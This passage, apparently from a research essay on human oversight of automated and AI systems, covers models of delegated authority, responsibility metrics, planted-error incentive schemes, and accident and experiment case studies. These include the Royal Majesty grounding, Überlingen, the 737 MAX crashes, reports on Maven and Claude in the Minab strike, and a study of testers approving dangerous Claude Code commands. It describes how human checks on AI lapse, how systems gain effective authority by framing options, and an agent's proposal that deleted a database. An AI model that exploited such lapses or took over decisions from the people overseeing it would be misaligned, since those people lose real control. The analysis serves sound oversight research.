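In the model, a human subordinate who has found nothing prefers to admit it, because a blind guess could be disastrous for him too. A language model can produce an equally confident proposal whether or not it has good grounds. If the weak program in the table always proposed something, four out of five proposals would be guesses, and the manager could not safely accept them without checking. With the strong program, only one in twenty would be a guess, so she would have less reason to check.

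Effort also doesn't reliably make people informed, although the model assumes it does. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who reviewed a record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. Showing the steps gave useful context but could also encourage people to rely too much on the agent. A manager who spends an hour on such a record may wrongly think she is informed.

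The manager's own research may also depend on the program. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI, and argues that a system can gain real authority by drawing up the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep the final approval. If the program chose the three suppliers that the manager compared, the order would still count as her decision under the model, but the program would have determined much of it.

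One of the model's arguments for loosening control does not apply when the subordinate is a program. A human subordinate tries harder when the boss is less likely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that it is best for a firm to keep its managers somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded manager can credibly promise not to interfere. This encouragement does not affect a program's effort, so overloading its supervisor only reduces how much of its work is checked.

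The loss can be large. If the manager supervises five strong programs instead of one, and the burden of checking depends on her total effort, her chance of being informed about any one order falls from 12% to about 2%, and the programs decide 93% of the orders. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for research on how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. In the model, even a manager who never tires checks each program less as the number of programs grows.

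Deadlines have a similar effect. When a delay uses up part of a product's useful life, the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves the proposal without checking it.

### Who gets the last word

Giving people the final say might keep them attentive. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to study when an employer should give formal authority to a worker and when to an AI. The AI finds the employer's preferred option with some probability and at no extra cost, while the worker must make an effort to learn anything.

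In one simple version of the model, the AI finds an answer 90% of the time, and its answer is worth 90% as much to the worker as the worker's own favourite. If the AI has the final say, the worker becomes informed in 10% of cases. If the worker has the final say, this rises to 19%, but the AI's answer still decides 73% of cases. Giving workers the final say therefore makes them more attentive, but not as attentive as they would be without a good AI. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes recruiters who behaved much like this.

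A mediocre AI can make the results worse than having no AI. In the same version, a worker who shares the employer's preferences and has no AI finds the best option every time. With an AI that finds it half the time, the worker also finds it only half the time, and both miss it a quarter of the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sometimes do better with an AI that is less reliable than the best available, or with one whose choices the worker dislikes enough to want to pre-empt them.

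### The share of the outcome that depends on the person

Other researchers have tried to measure influence directly. The counterfactual pivotality model defines a component's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made its action decisive. Each voter on the winning side of a 2–1 vote scores 1, because changing that vote alone would have changed the result. After a 3–0 vote, each voter scores ½, because one other person would have had to switch first. In the database case, Grigorev and the agent each score 1, because either could have prevented the deletion alone. These scores show that both mattered, but they don't show whose judgment prevailed.

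Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that this measure looks back at one known outcome, whereas designers need to know a person's average contribution over many future ones. Their alternative uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. They define the human share of an outcome Z as

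Resp(Z) = H(Z | the machine's variables) / H(Z)

The human share is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know everything the machine observed, inferred and recommended, divided by the initial uncertainty. It is 0 if that information lets us predict the outcome perfectly and 1 if it doesn't help at all.

Suppose a program recommends "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a person follows either recommendation 70% of the time. Knowing the recommendation leaves

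−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

The outcome is also evenly split, so its entropy is one bit and the human share is 88%. If the person follows 97% of the recommendations, about 0.19 bits of entropy remain and the human share falls to 19%.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not. The operator has some independent information and always makes the final decision. They assume the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the human share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. These figures assume the operator and the machine's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If they disagree strongly, the operator relies less on the machine,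 and the share can rise to 40% or 50% even when the machine is three times as good.

The share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it. These arrangements correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Douer and Meyer ignore time pressure, which could make a real difference between the two arrangements, but their result supports the suspicion that the level is a poor measure of the operator's influence. They conclude that merely requiring a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because the person may be blamed while contributing very little.

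These predictions are for an ideal operator, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) distinguishes them from the share of responsibility that people's actual choices imply and from how responsible people feel.

The number also depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. For example, a coding agent might ask permission to run one of eight equally likely commands, and a programmer might refuse 3% of requests at random. If the outcome is "approved or refused", the programmer's share is 100%, because the agent's request always amounts to "please approve" and doesn't help predict the answer. If the outcome of the same behaviour is instead which command runs, if any, its entropy is about 3.1 bits. Knowing the request reduces this to 0.19 bits, so the programmer's share is 6%.

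The formula attributes to the person whatever the machine's output fails to predict, so it counts random refusals as a human contribution. Someone who ignored the machine and decided by coin toss would score 100%.

### Agreement and deference

A more serious problem arises when the person is good at the job. Suppose an expert and a program judge the same evenly split cases, and each is right 98.5% of the time. The expert never sees the program's output, and their mistakes are unrelated. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong:

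0.985² + 0.015² ≈ 97%

Suppose an expert has a program's output available but makes the final decisions herself, and would make the same ones without it. If the output predicts her decision 97% of the time, her share of responsibility on Douer and Meyer's measure is only 19%. A colleague who never examines a case, and accepts the program's output in all but a random 3% of cases, gets the same score.

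Douer and Meyer's formula measures the person's unique contribution, which is small when an expert nearly always agrees with a program. That is useful to someone deciding whether to employ the expert. But the same calculation in the other direction gives the program a unique share of zero, since the expert's choice fully determines the outcome. The remaining 81% is information that both of them have. The formula counts this shared information against the person, so it makes a competent expert look like someone who simply defers to the program.

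More observations of the same kind would not help tell the expert and her colleague apart, because they agree with the program equally often. A researcher has to change the program's output and see whether the decision changes.

| | Expert who judges alone | Colleague who never checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the program's normal output | 97% | 97% |
| Human share on the ResQu formula | 19% | 19% |
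| Follows an output that a researcher has made wrong | 1.5% | 97% |

The expert gives the altered answer only when she makes the same mistake herself. Statisticians distinguish P(Z | Y), the probability of an outcome when we see a certain recommendation, from P(Z | do(Y)), its probability when we set the recommendation ourselves. Logs of coding sessions can show how the decisions were divided, but they normally provide data only for estimating the first. Researchers can estimate the second by intervening, for instance by swapping a dangerous command into an agent's request.

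A swap shows whose output settles the decision, but not why a person follows a wrong answer. The person may have deferred, accepting the answer without checking it, or may have checked it and missed the error, as the reviewers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies did. To tell these apart, a researcher could plant some errors that are easy to find and others that are hard. People who check should catch more of the easy ones, while people who defer should accept both kinds about equally often.

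Employers can use planted errors too. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports a finding by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI becomes more reliable. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that if an employer pays only for the accuracy of the final work, the pay needed to sustain any given level of checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

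Suppose a worker checks an AI's output with effort x, between 0 and 1, which is the chance of catching an error and costs the worker x²/2. If the AI errs with probability p and the employer pays the worker R for each correct result, effort raises the expected pay by only Rpx, so the worker chooses x = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer has to pay 5 per correct result when the AI errs one time in ten, and 500 when it errs one time in a thousand.

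To remedy this, Yin and colleagues propose making the AI's output deliberately wrong on a small random fraction of tasks and paying a bonus for each correction. If 5% of the tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the worker again chooses an effort of 0.5, at an average cost of 0.25 per task, however good the AI is. The worker knows that some tasks contain planted errors but must not be able to tell which. If the planted errors look unlike the AI's natural ones, people may learn to catch only the planted ones.

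### Conditions for being in control

All these models concern who settles a decision. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start instead from whether people get what they want. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable, but would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. They list four conditions:

1. Whoever is in control can set goals and change them.
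2. There is a working control loop: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening.
3. The system has "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever its surroundings are likely to throw at it.
4. The goals of its parts are sufficiently aligned with the goal of the whole.

The purchasing manager with the strong program meets the first condition because she can decide what makes a supplier good and change her mind. She can still intervene in her control loop by rejecting any order, but her sensing is now limited because she is informed about only 12% of orders.

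For the third condition, Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. The manager can reject every unsuitable order but will reject only those she has studied. Formal authority gives her the first kind of capacity, but the second kind has to match the problems that arise.

The fourth condition depends on a. When a is 0.9, the hospital gets the right supplier 87% of the time. For Chin and colleagues, how reliable is reliable enough depends on the context, and 87% may be enough for stationery but not for blood products. If it is enough, the manager is in control of purchasing even though the program settles most of the orders. When a is 0.3 and she believes it is 0.9, the hospital gets the right supplier 37% of the time and she is not in control, even though her rights and her work are the same.

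Chin and colleagues also distinguish levels of control. A shepherd with a dog can control a flock without controlling each sheep. Similarly, the manager could give up control of individual orders and keep control of purchasing as a whole, as long as she notices the eight disagreements in eleven and has the program corrected. This would take her much less checking than deciding most orders herself.

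A person can also have authority but little control, as when the Palau's navigator had the conn (the authority to direct the ship's movements) but could barely steer.

People can also lose control without a machine gaining it. Grigorev's control loop failed at sensing, because he did not know which resources the state file listed. The agent's proposal may have determined which command ran, but the command did not achieve the agent's goal either.

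## Accident investigations

Equipment failures sometimes make a machine's output wrong while people are relying on it, as researchers do deliberately when they plant errors. Investigators then use recorders, wreckage and testimony to work out what each instrument showed and how each person responded.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the navigation error to a loose cable.

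The cable connecting the ship's satellite receiver to its antenna began to fail about 52 minutes after departure. Investigators could not establish why. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, compass and speed log. This method does not correct for wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship sideways at an average of half a knot, enough to put it 17 miles off its track by the following night.

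The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and displaying the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' main console. It could also have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver also marked its data as invalid. The autopilot was not programmed to read that mark, because its manufacturer expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop transmitting.

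The autopilot calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. But both calculations now used the same compass and speed log, so the two positions stayed almost identical while the ship moved away from both.

| Component | Information it had | Information it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Compass heading and speed | Satellite signals |
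| Autopilot and map display | The receiver's estimated position | Any indication that it was an estimate |
| Loran-C, a separate radio receiver | The ship's true position, at least at the end | None that mattered, but the autopilot did not compare the two receivers |
| Lookouts | A view of lights and water | The positions on the chart and map |
| Officer on watch | The map, the lookouts' reports and access to both receivers | A loud alarm |
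| Master (the ship's captain) | The map, the chart and his officers' reports | The lookouts' reports |

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the positions from the satellite receiver, so the chart always agreed with the map. On the Palau, a bad bearing usually produced a triangle that the plotter could see, but a single position copied from a receiver gives no such sign of error.

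The chief officer testified that he had compared the positions from the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, it would by then have been about 14 miles off its track. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

At about 18:45 he saw a radar target at the time, bearing and distance he expected for the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun prevented him from seeing the buoy itself. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. He told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy and that he had detected it on radar, but did not mention that he had been unable to confirm it by eye.

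The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. The next buoy never appeared, but when the master telephoned to ask about it, the second officer said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy.

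The master came to the bridge at about 22:00, looked at the chart and the map, and asked about the buoy again. He left satisfied ten minutes later. The chart, the map and the second officer's false report all depended on the satellite receiver, so his three apparent sources of reassurance were not independent.

A few minutes later a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. At about 22:20 the ship veered unexpectedly, and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar at a longer range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

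The crew had time to prevent this. A depth alarm might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes earlier, but somebody had left it at its harbour setting of zero instead of the usual three metres. Switching the radar from its 6-mile to its 12-mile range would also have revealed the island. Even as late as the master's last visit, checking the Loran-C receiver would probably have been enough to prevent the accident.

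The NTSB gave the probable cause as the officers' overreliance on the automated system, the company's inadequate training, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. It concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". It recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, and systems that compare positions from independent receivers.

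### How authority drifted on the bridge

The grounding of the Royal Majesty is the closest case to authority drift in a navigation team. The officers kept the right to change course, and company rules required them to call the master if an expected navigation mark did not appear. In practice, the map took priority over a missing buoy or a lookout's report, though nobody had decided that it should.

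With the cable loose, the displayed position was increasingly wrong for more than 33 hours, but all three watch officers and the master continued to defer to it.

The officers did not always trust the receiver. Earlier interruptions to its signal had made the map jump about, which the crew called "chopping", and had usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm. The officers would then switch the autopilot to another mode until the receiver recovered. They seem to have come to rely on this alarm instead of watching for the letters on the receiver's screen, although they knew what the letters meant. On the last voyage, the failure caused neither chopping nor the loud alarm.

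There is less evidence for how the practice developed. The NTSB suggests that three and a half years of reliable service may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed two independent sources. But nobody had recorded how often they compared the receivers in 1992, so the investigators could not measure a decline. The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks before the grounding. He may have learned the practice he found there, and probably did not become less careful over years of using this equipment.

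### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

At about 21:35 UTC on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over southern Germany, near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard. The rules left doubt about whose instruction came first, whereas in the Royal Majesty's case they were clear enough about who commanded the ship. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

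Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance device called TCAS, which exchanges signals with similar devices on nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to come dangerously close, their devices coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

Both aircraft were following their air traffic control clearances on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar. It had also disabled the main telephone system, so controllers in Karlsruhe who noticed the danger could not reach him.

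| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | The devices warn both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The devices tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports by radio that it is descending on the device's advice |
| 8 | The Tupolev's device tells its crew to climb faster |
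| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller could see both aircraft on radar but did not know what the devices had advised, and he missed the Boeing's report while dealing with another flight. The devices had no information about his instruction. Only the Tupolev's crew had received both orders. In the cockpit recording, transcribed in an appendix to the BFU report, the words "It says 'climb'" are met with the reply "He is guiding us down", and one of the pilots then asks "Descend?"

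The crew of the aircraft that collided with the Boeing had about half a minute to change direction. Obeying their collision-avoidance device would almost certainly have prevented the collision, because the Boeing was already descending. The controller could have separated the aircraft safely by acting a minute or so earlier. When he noticed the conflict, he told the crew to descend, which was a reasonable way to separate the aircraft except that the Boeing's crew was about to receive the same instruction from its device.

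The Boeing's crew followed the device and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so the two crews gave effective authority to different components. The Tupolev's crew had no settled rule to depart from, so this was not authority drift. Its operating manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and the device as an additional aid, but the device's designers assumed that pilots would always follow it. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, international rules were ambiguous, and national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

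The investigators identified the controller's late response and the Tupolev crew's descent against the device's advice as immediate causes. They also blamed the inconsistent rules and the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide, which had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. News reports emphasised different findings. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* named the people nearest to the collision in its headline, while FlightGlobal described Skyguide as the most widely criticised party.

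The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide aviation standards, changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow the device's advice even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They report the advice by radio, and the controller then stops trying to change their flight path until they report that the conflict is over. This is a handover with agreed words, like the one on the Palau. Engineers also revised the device's software so that it would more reliably reverse its advice if one crew did not follow it.

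Überlingen and the Royal Majesty seem to teach opposite lessons about deferring to machines. The ship's officers should have doubted the display, and they had hours to compare it with other sources. The Tupolev's crew should have obeyed the device without stopping to check, because they had only seconds to act and its advice was safe only if both crews followed it. Pausing to form their own view could defeat that coordination.

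### The 737 MAX: authority given without telling the crew

Pilots cannot decide whether to follow or overrule a system they do not know exists. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

Boeing added software called MCAS to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s. If the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could counter this with switches on their control columns, but MCAS could act again after a pause.

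Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, while the other worked properly. An alert meant to warn crews when the sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the crash in October 2019. It describes how the captain repeatedly countered the nose-down movements made by the MCAS software, then handed control to the first officer. The first officer made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived. The crew could have stopped MCAS by switching off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. A different crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. But that crew's written report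 did not mention the step, so the next crew did not learn about it.

The Indonesian investigators found nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor, incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the absence of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training. Boeing had asked the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the regulator had agreed. Meanwhile, Boeing had increased the amount by which the software could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator's training specialists about the system. (A jury later acquitted the only one of the two whom prosecutors charged.)

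Boeing's designers decided what the software could do and recorded the decision in engineering documents, so this was not authority drift. The pilots still had formal authority over the aircraft, but the company had given a component the power to work against them and had not told them. An investigator can discover such an arrangement by looking for the decision and for the people who knew about it. Drift may leave no decision to find, so investigators have to look for evidence of it in changes in what people do.

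The remedies also differ. The Lion Air crew needed to know that MCAS existed, whereas the Royal Majesty's officers already understood the letters on their receiver and needed a reason to look at them. But information alone was not enough to prevent the second MCAS crash. After the first, Boeing and the regulator told airlines how to stop the unwanted stabiliser movement. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

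Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, focused on MCAS, while the NTSB objected that it gave too little attention to the crew's actions, including their failure to reduce engine thrust. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, activate only once for each high-angle event, and never move the stabiliser so far that pilots could not counter it with the control column. Regulators also required simulator training.

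### Maven and the school in Minab

Official findings settle many questions about these earlier accidents, but none are yet public for the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

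One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Press accounts largely agree that the intelligence behind the Minab school strike was out of date. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the military had not updated its record of the site after the site changed. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but the resulting note did not reach the people choosing targets because the military's systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike,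 report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

There is much less agreement about AI's role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) relays a Semafor account in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed the strike on human failures. These accounts may be compatible, since software can recommend a target based on a record that people failed to correct.

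Reports also differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The published reports do not consistently distinguish the model from the rest of Maven, which would be necessary to establish who suggested what.

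Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab.

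Even if Petraeus is right, this establishes only who held formal authority. Neither his statement nor Amodei's describes what that person saw or did.

The speed of the campaign does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one about every 86 seconds. If a hypothetical 50 teams had worked in parallel throughout that day, though, each target could have received 72 minutes of a team's attention. Officers may also have reviewed many targets before the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that operators have exceedingly short windows for review. That is a reason for concern about the process in general, but it is not a finding about the school.

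A slower review might have failed too if the reviewers had used the same outdated record. The military has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If the new software checks against the same record, it may still confirm a mistake, just as the Royal Majesty's autopilot confirmed the receiver's position.

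The Pentagon's investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post). Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that the Pentagon's report had been almost finished for months and would stay unpublished until at least after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, O'Connor reports.

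Some of the review's contents may have leaked. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the review found three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's Maven system. The headline mentions only the AI system. "Reliance" could mean that officers deferred to Maven by accepting a recommendation without checking it, or only that they used Maven to find information and it did not contain the analyst's note.

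To tell who had effective authority over the strike, we would need the published findings to include what Maven displayed about the school, whether it recommended the strike, what other evidence the reviewers could see, and how long their review took. Knowing how often the same reviewers rejected Maven's recommendations, and why, would also help. Without this information, we can conclude that an outdated record had terrible consequences, but not that the power to choose targets had moved from officers to software.

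### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators know the outcome, which makes some evidence look more important than it did at the time. The red lights near Nantucket now seem like an obvious warning, but to the second officer they were a few lights during a routine watch, when the map showed the ship within 200 metres of its track. The chief officer's mistake is even easier to understand, because the wrong buoy appeared just where he expected the right one.

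The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who had been told how an event turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who had not, and were largely unaware of the effect. An investigator can reduce this problem by reconstructing what each person knew at each moment. Johnson did this in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) by building a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. Such a timeline shows what information was available, but whether someone should have recognised its importance remains a matter of judgment.

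Testimony can also be unreliable. The Royal Majesty's officers described their checks after the ship grounded, when they had reasons to make those checks sound thorough. The automatic log showed when the satellite data had failed, because it had recorded impossible headings from the satellite receiver, but no instrument recorded whether anyone had looked at the Loran-C screen.

Investigators also usually begin with a failure. If another ship's receiver had lost its antenna and an officer had noticed the letters within an hour, there would probably have been no public inquiry. Near misses can provide some of these missing cases. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets almost collided after one crew followed a controller's instructions and the other followed its collision-avoidance device. The international rules had not changed when much the same conflict occurred over Überlingen 17 months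 later.

The most serious gap concerns the occasions when deference prevented harm. Suppose that officers disagree with their display 1,000 times, and that the display is right 990 times. If they always accept it, they make 10 mistakes, and an accident report may describe one of them. If they always trust their own judgment, they make 990. The report would accurately describe a case in which deference caused harm, but a reader could not tell from it that deferring was the better policy. (The best policy would be to find a way of recognising the 10.)

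Comparisons between people with and without AI have the same problem. O'Connor compares Minab with the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people. That case involved no AI, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Two disasters cannot show whether people make such errors more often with AI or without it. That would require counting the decisions people made with and without the software, including the strikes they called off.

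## Controlled experiments on deferring to automation and AI

In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same task and make the machine right for some of them and wrong for others. They can't make this comparison with an accident like the Royal Majesty's, because they can't repeat the voyage with the antenna cable attached to see what the officers would have done. Experiments also include cases where following the machine helped, which accident reports leave out.

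To tell deference from agreement, researchers have to show people some wrong outputs. Some people would have made the same mistake unaided, so researchers also need a comparison group that saw the right output or none. The difference between the groups shows how often the machine's output changed the result.

### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. It produces two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not alert them to it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid even though other evidence contradicts it.

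*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button each time the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Those students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

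The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Despite these errors, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused.

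A later experiment in the same report tested ways of reducing these errors, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference, nor did telling students they must verify instructions or showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but not omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts have it too. Skitka's result is compatible with this, but it shows that training people about the errors themselves can make commission errors less common.

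The evidence on accountability is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they imposed similar demands on airline pilots in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there, so people's reports of what they checked may be unreliable.

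### One dangerous command

A coding agent that asks permission before each command gives its user many chances to stop it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people use those chances. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers were told it was a coding study and knew someone was evaluating them, but they did not know the study was about how they handled permission prompts.

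Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the text had changed. The researchers also gave the same commands to "auto mode", which replaces most of the prompts with a classifier that sorts commands into safe and risky ones.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands the two disagreed on, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

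| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added little to the automated check. They caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might read them more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

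Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. Approving dozens of harmless requests may teach people to stop reading them, but some of the decline could instead reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Those who got through 50 prompts before theirs appeared may have been clicking quickly from the start, and Anthropic does not say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command.

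The commands were clearly dangerous, so most approvals probably came from not reading them properly, which is deference, rather than from reading them and misjudging the risk. However, a tester could also have understood the command and approved it because none of the code was theirs and they were being paid to get through a coding task. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. We can't tell which effect was larger, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often developers would stop a command that threatened their own work.

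Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers, where it also promoted longer unattended work as a benefit. This interest is more of a concern for the comparison with auto mode than for the count of approvals, which it gives no reason to doubt, because Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the classifier stopped in these sessions. A classifier that stopped every command would score 100%. Anthropic also doesn't say who wrote the dangerous commands or whether they resembled examples used to develop the classifier.

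### Wrong answers from a chatbot

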